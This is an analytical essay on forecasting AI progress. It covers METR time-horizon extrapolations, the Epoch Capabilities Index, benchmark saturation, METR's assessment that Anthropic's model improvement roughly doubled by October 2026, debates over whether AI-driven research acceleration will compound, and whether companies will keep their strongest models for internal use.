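Much of the remaining work in AI research calls for judgment, which a program can't easily score. METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These grades show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate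 a doubling time. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### From 27 hours to a month of work

If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches *H* is

months = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings. The table compares METR's latest doubling time with its earlier estimate of seven months for models released since 2019, described in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The 80% row uses the *β* of 0.6 from the earlier example.

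| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work, half the time | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A month of work, 80% of the time | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours), half the time | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Public models would reach the first target around September 2027 at the faster pace and around the end of May 2028 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability delays the date about as much as assuming the slower pace.

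The first assumption in this calculation is that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. It also saw no slowdown that would suggest an S-shaped curve, but such a curve looks exponential early on, so past data cannot rule out a later slowdown.

It also assumes that 27 hours is the right starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because doubling every task's length would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. But the horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between individual people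 would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the first date in the table by about four months at the faster pace.

The doubling time may be biased if METR timed stronger people on its harder tasks. METR would then have recorded those tasks as shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

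The least secure assumption is that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a curve that allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with length. They found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

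They see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the old pattern. If tasks of 30 to 167 hours are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could pass through that range in much less than nine months without any unusual progress. If difficulty rises steeply within that range, the horizon could stall even while models keep improving.

The refitted model also produces an ability score for each AI that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original estimates, so METR's chart may be a better guide to how fast ability is growing on these tasks than to how many hours of work AI can do.

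### Horizons on real work

Even a correct forecast for METR's tasks may not apply to other work. METR found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in several other domains, but their lengths differed widely. In 2025, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software. If that ratio still held, 27 hours on software tasks would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on these screen-based tasks.

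OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, even within AI research, the company's models did less well on tasks that employees assigned them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such internal data discredit the popular extrapolations. Naam estimated METR-style time horizons for particular models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compared them with horizons from the companies' real work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

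In another comparison, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes). Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's tests. METR's later result of 27 hours was for 50% reliability, and would imply only about five and a half hours at 80% if *β* is 0.6. That is still 27 times OpenAI's figure. Real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete, which would shorten any worker's measured horizon. Naam discusses this objection.

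A constant gap would delay the forecasts without making the trend wrong. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, they would reach any given length about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is a bigger problem for the forecasts. If that continues, the doubling time is longer for real work and the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but it is reason enough not to treat the first row of the table as a forecast for research jobs.

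Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* by giving six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its own index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

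1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link the tests they took.

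The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks become too easy, provided that harder ones overlap with them. However, its scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work, because a score of 174 is only meaningful relative to other scores.

Claude Fable 5.2 set that record in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. It scored five points higher than the previous best, 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

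To test for a break in the trend, an analyst can fit one straight line to the scores and then a second line whose slope may change at some date. The bent line will always fit at least as well because it has more freedom. The analyst therefore needs to test whether it fits better than chance would explain, after allowing for the search for the most favorable date. It also helps to check whether the bent line predicts scores that the analyst didn't use to fit it.

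Such a test detects faster progress only after it has been under way for some time. Suppose progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28, and individual models typically land three points above or below the trend. After a month, the best model should be only about one point above the old trend. The difference takes about five months to reach six points, twice the usual scatter.

Epoch AI looked for accelerations in capability trends and found them on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find one on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on that setup, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. But the benchmark had only about a year of data from before models learned to reason step by step, so Epoch AI could have missed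 a real acceleration.

A sudden rise is also easy to confuse with faster growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's own version of the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that, looking only at public models, one can argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but considers that explanation ruled out once unreleased models are added. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well.

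Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress makes a one-time jump or speeds up for good. Suppose a threshold is 28 points away and progress is 14 points a year, so reaching it would take two years. A one-time jump of seven points brings the threshold six months closer. Doubling the rate of progress brings it a year closer, and would bring a threshold twice as far away two years closer.

### Surges and gradual gains

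An index can rise steadily while performance on particular tasks changes abruptly. In the METR curve with a *β* of 0.6, a model's chance of success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% over 7.3 doublings of the horizon. That takes about 26 months at the current pace and 51 months at the older one. If someone's job consists of such tasks, AI could go from failing at most of them to completing most of them within a few years.

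*New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), an April announcement from the research group MIT FutureTech, presents METR's findings as evidence for the view that AI capabilities advance in surges, which could take workers by surprise if they occurred across the economy. The group said its new research overturned this view.

How early AI's partial success on long tasks gives warning depends on how closely success is tied to task length, which *β* measures. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a task that takes a person 100 hours, a *β* of 0.6 implies a success rate of about 2%, so people who do that work will see almost no sign of AI's progress. A *β* of 0.15 implies a success rate of about 27%. In that case AI improves on short and long tasks together, and partial success gives an earlier warning.

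Data from outside software suggest the second pattern may be common. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR also found a weak link for questions about videos, but the link is strong overall in its software tasks. AI could therefore improve rapidly at software work and more gradually at many other jobs.

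A weak link also makes the time horizon unstable. With a *β* of 0.15, a model's horizon would quadruple if its chance of success on tasks at its original horizon rose from 50% to 57%. A forecaster who looked only at the horizon would report a large gain, although most users would barely notice a change.

### How benchmarks lose their value

Benchmarks can quickly approach saturation, the point where scores are too near the maximum to tell models apart. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on which the best score was 8%. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

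Scores will probably rise by fewer percentage points per month, even if AI keeps improving at the same pace. On the log-odds scale that METR and Epoch AI use, the rise from 8% to 74.2% was a gain of 3.5 over about 22 months. Rising from 74.2% to 90% would be a gain of only 1.1, which would take about seven more months at the same pace. Beyond 90%, wrong or ambiguous answer keys could account for much of the remaining gap to 100%. If 8% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect expert would score around 92%, and a model that scored higher would probably be reproducing mistakes.

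The two scores are also harder to compare than they look, because tools such as web search can raise a score without any change in the underlying model. Such tools also add to the risk of contamination, in which the model has seen the answers in its training data or finds them online during the test. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions, and 20% of all the questions have leaked. It will score 60%, and readers can't tell from the score alone which ten points came from the leak. Testing the model on new, private questions can expose the difference until those questions leak too.

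Companies also choose what to publish and when. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarizes Cotra's concern that a developer could have a much better model than its public scores reflect. Since companies usually announce scores when they release a model, a delayed release can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would give outsiders regular data, although companies could still train for the tests they knew they had to report.

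Even an uncontaminated, fully reported score can mislead, as GPT-4's bar exam result did. Cotra calls benchmarks "clean and contained", unlike the messy work they are supposed to represent. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is weak evidence that a model could decide which questions a laboratory should work on for the next year.

### Mathematics as a test case

AI has gone well beyond exams in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By October 2026, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

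The competition results were a useful leading indicator. The Olympiad result came about 15 months before the Millennium Prize result, and a count of famous problems solved by AI would have stayed at zero for almost all of that period. But many people had reason to discount the Olympiad result, since its problems have known solutions and students solve them in a few hours. It looks more like a signal now that we know what followed.

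Patel thinks AI's progress in mathematics is a leading indicator of its progress in AI research. AI has done well on clearly stated, easily checked mathematical problems, mainly by being persistent and connecting ideas from distant fields. Patel argues that much of AI research rewards the same strengths. For example, modern language models rely on the transformer, a design introduced in a 2017 paper, but researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many such missed opportunities.

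The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. He sees "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that such abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that improves its models, even if no one understands why it works.

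This is a strong reply to the claim that AI must be able to invent new fields before it can speed up AI research, but it is weaker evidence that AI can take over all of AI research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computation, but testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Results from small experiments also do not always hold at a larger scale. A system therefore needs better judgment about which ideas to test than it would if it could quickly check and discard thousands of bad guesses.

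By Amdahl's law, if AI did 70% of AI research almost instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go about 3.3 times faster. AI could produce such a large speedup without asking any profound questions. But the remaining 30% would limit further gains, and it could well include choosing which experiments to run.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, then as progress in mathematics speeds up, it will become a worse guide to AI's other capabilities. METR's failed evaluation designs support the existence of a gap, and Kapoor said the weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because models have improved on both kinds of task and no common scale exists for comparing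 a proof with a research plan.

The mathematical results should raise the probability of rapid automation in AI research, because they removed one reason to doubt it, the belief that models could only recombine known answers to easy problems. But the results would also be likely if AI remained poor at open-ended work, so their likelihood ratio is modest. AI-designed evaluations that METR's own researchers chose to use would be better evidence for Patel's forecast than solving a Millennium Prize problem, though less spectacular.

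## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI's results in mathematics are only indirect evidence about AI research. Measurements from inside AI companies are more direct, and they should give earlier warning. If AI helps researchers find better methods, test scores should start rising faster some months later, and the economy would change after that. This supports Sarma and colleagues' view that the speedup of AI research is the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

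A claim that AI makes research three times faster could refer to how long a researcher takes to do one task, how much valuable research they do in a day, or how fast an AI company's models improve. The same AI tools can produce very different figures for each.

### From faster coding to faster progress

By Amdahl's law, if a researcher spends half the day writing code and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the researcher becomes only about 1.8 times as productive. Even if the coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as productive.

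Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep writing code and doing other work in the same proportions, but researchers at Anthropic seem to have changed those proportions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, and that other work took half of everyone's time, code output could have at most doubled. So people must have found uses for extra code. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

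Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what eight times the code is worth with a standard economic formula (the Cobb–Douglas production function):

productivity = *M*^*β*

*M* is the factor by which code output rose, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is one half and *M* is 8, researchers are about 2.8 times as productive. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

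The result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is low when two inputs are useful only together, like left and right shoes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
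| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding much faster to explain the output. A smaller speedup is enough if extra code is a good substitute, since researchers then spend most of their time coding. These differences in coding time and speedup almost cancel, partly because of a mathematical coincidence that holds near a factor of eight.

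The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. In one METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, true output rose by a factor of 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a productivity gain of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as code to diagram all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the model.

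Productivity in this sense is a demanding measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, at a factor of four, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who, without AI, could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking.

Even employees like that would not make models improve four times as fast, because research also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

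research speedup = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a 2.8-fold productivity gain makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take a gain of about 3.5-fold.

### What the companies measure

Most figures companies publish measure performance on particular tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large gain on useful work, but it does not mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already removed the easy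 inefficiencies from the code they rely on most.

The share of research that Claude leads, rather than assists with, would be a more informative measure. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Like the percentage of a checklist completed, this share may rise quickly while AI takes over the easier projects, then more slowly.

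Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026 their median answer was that it quadrupled their output. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely if "output" meant productivity in the sense above. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. The survey was weak evidence for this reassuring conclusion, and the more dramatic polls since then are weak evidence too.

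### Trials with programmers

The strongest reason to distrust such answers is a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

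A later survey by METR (2026) suggests that this kind of error may be common. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. Respondents put the figure at 2 for March 2026. They also reported a median speedup of 3. METR expected the speedup to exceed the gain in value, because people spend some of the time they save on less important work.

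METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original group (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

These figures are probably too low, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI saves 80% of the time on two of them and nothing on the rest. If the programmer withholds those two, the measured saving is zero, although AI would have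 saved 16% of the total time.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some people away. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably helping more than in early 2025 but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

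Neither trial measured AI researchers, let alone researchers using the models of late 2026. The trials are more useful as evidence that self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up. People's reluctance to work without AI is also informative, although they may simply enjoy using it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve avoids having to ask people how productive they feel. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys and data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased Anthropic models, though METR neither requested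 nor received access to them.

The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most of the company's employees could use it, so unreleased models could appear on the same timeline as public ones. It then compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
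| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1, which would leave hardly any speedup to explain, and 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

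METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It is unclear from the public data which explanation is right. Anthropic's models also improved fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

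AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR called the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

The estimate of AI's share is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest cause. If the rate is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the rate by about 1.7. This matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved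 their forecasts earlier.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster, which is a plausible commercial reason. Readers are left with the benchmark analysis, which alone is compatible with almost no acceleration, and METR's statement that the rest of the evidence supports a figure near 2.

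There are reasons to take METR's word seriously. It accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, and it reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

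The result also surprised people who might have been expected to look for it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. The finding is somewhat more credible because the people who made it did not expect it, but METR's team was not unanimous, and the assessment covers only one company.

### Anthropic's threshold

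Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions as summarized by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

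In April 2026, Anthropic said that the speedup it got from AI was "well short" of a lasting doubling, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company still thought its research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. But it was less confident, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress.

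Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2, closer to the threshold than the public version suggested. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

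In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost three months after the risk report. If progress runs at twice the earlier rate, three months bring what used to take six, so even a short delay in publishing such a measurement takes away much of the warning it could give.

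That week, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

That is a reasonable reading, but not the only one. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic progressed unusually fast during an earlier period, the baseline should be higher and the ratio lower. If AI was already helping considerably by 2025, the baseline could be lower. It is also unclear whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it. The overall rate of 1.9 and the AI contribution of 1.7 are close enough to a doubling that whether the threshold has been met depends on these details.

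A threshold of this kind can also miss fast progress from other causes. Kwa gives the example of a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two, so the company would only just reach the threshold.

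### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra argues that researchers must be getting far more help than the doubling suggests. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. METR found that growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, so better methods must account for all of it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and efficiency three- to sixfold. If computing power keeps growing at that rate and overall progress doubles on a logarithmic scale, methods must improve roughly 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

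Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. To find them two to three times as fast without more computing power, researchers would need four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. They would need still more because they would use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. She notes that this fits the staff polls that gave a figure of 12.

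The agreement is not very reassuring, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5. The two are consistent if productivity roughly quadrupled in five months or if AI was already helping a lot with work other than coding. Otherwise, the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks, or AI may have caused less of it.

Cotra also makes a larger claim, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation, not taken from Cotra's article, shows how that could happen. Anthropic's models made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. If the rate doubled again after every two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. However many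 rounds followed, they would take less than a year in total.

This conclusion depends on the rate doubling repeatedly. METR's main analysis compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it can't show whether the rate was still rising during the year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But that is weaker evidence than a measured increase would be, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

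Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of this feedback loop, each improvement leads to another one *k* times as large. The loop sustains itself if *k* is at least 1. If *k* is less than 1, the improvements get smaller and add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the original one. Naam's estimate would correspond to a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to each original improvement.

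Naam argues from diminishing returns. As ideas get harder to find, each further gain takes more resources, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. Cotra accepts much of this. Suppose a company used to need 50% more research labor every year to keep progress steady. In a standard growth model, sustaining twice that pace requires labor to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, every year. If the number of human researchers still grows by 50% a year, AI has to become 1.5 times as helpful every year to sustain the doubled pace.

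Whether that requirement is hard to meet depends on how fast AI's help grows. The increase from 2.5 to 10 in five months would exceed it many times over. But if AI's help had grown that much, we would expect progress to have sped up noticeably between the spring and October. If progress did not speed up, returns are diminishing sharply and Naam is closer to right.

Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's data now show one at Anthropic under most reasonable analyses. This does not refute Naam's claim about the strength of the loop, because AI could double the pace of research once by taking over most of the coding, then add little more until it could also choose good experiments. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could lead to a different conclusion.

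Genewein and colleagues, writing about the path from AGI to superintelligence, likewise say that feedback could produce faster-than-exponential growth. They expect frictions to slow this growth eventually, giving an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when the frictions would begin. Even a temporary surge could have large effects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) described even a threefold acceleration as unprecedented, and METR now says it would not be surprised by an acceleration as high as threefold at Anthropic.

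The doubling is therefore much better supported than the forecast of superintelligence within a year. Either a strong or a weak loop could have produced a doubling by October 2026, so the finding is little evidence for one over the other. With a strong loop, as in the compounding calculation above, the rate would reach four times the old rate almost immediately and eight times within about six months. With a weak loop, it would stay near twice the old rate or fall. A second assessment in the spring of 2027, using the same method, would therefore be far more informative than the first.

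### Signs that people are handing over the work

Benchmarks may be too easy by then to show the difference, and Anthropic's are already approaching saturation. Cotra has proposed watching how companies work instead. Her indicators include AI writing code and doing most of the code review, and people delegating decisions to AI.

These indicators track the parts of research that still limit its pace. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware, so that percentage has limited room to rise. Reviewing code can still limit the pace. If writing code once took 80% of programmers' time and checking it took 20%, then AI that writes instantly makes them at most five times as fast while people still do all the checking. Once AI does most of the checking too, the fivefold limit no longer applies.

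Who decides which experiments to run matters for the same reason. A company that lets AI decide has delegated some of the research judgment that Anthropic said in April was speeding up less than engineering. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Delegation can also give a false alarm. Kwa points out that if AI makes coding fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read the code, and so would stop reviewing it whether or not it was good. A company in a race might hand over decisions for similar reasons. Figures on delegation would therefore be more informative alongside a record of how often people later had to reverse the AI's decisions or repair work it had approved.

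## Changes in how companies release models

Outsiders can rarely see how much of a company's research has been handed over to AI, but they can see which models the company sells. Some researchers therefore treat release decisions as a signal. A developer whose best model could greatly speed up AI research might gain more by using the model internally than by selling it. The public would then get weaker models while the company's own kept improving, so a widening gap between internal and public models would be a warning of a sharp shift.

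### What 25 researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would behave this way. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers, eight through workshops at two leading conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

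Seventeen of the 25 people thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed what companies would do with models that contribute meaningfully to AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer, such as that it would vary by company.

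The two counts are hard to reconcile, since adding all six qualified answers to the ten gives only 16. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to classify the transcripts for the second count. Only one of the researchers identified the recurring themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. The sample also wasn't random, and people who find the subject important were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are good evidence that informed people take the idea seriously, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many do.

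They are more useful for the reasons people gave. The table shows how many interviews included each one.

| Reason | Favors | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and stopping the abilities from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
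| Business model and company culture | Public release | 6 |
| Customers with valuable specialized uses | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets getting out anyway | Public release | 3 |

Companies have to choose between selling access to their models and using them for research, because a chip that is serving customers can't also run experiments. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, selling the computing would be the better use only if customers paid more than ten times its cost. The ratio should rise as models get better at research, so the incentive to keep models in-house should be strongest just before a sharp shift.

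On the other side, a startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, which requires growing revenue. Holding back a model also puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals release theirs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra explains that the leading company in *AI 2027* is far enough ahead to keep its best work internal while selling products slightly better than its competitors'.

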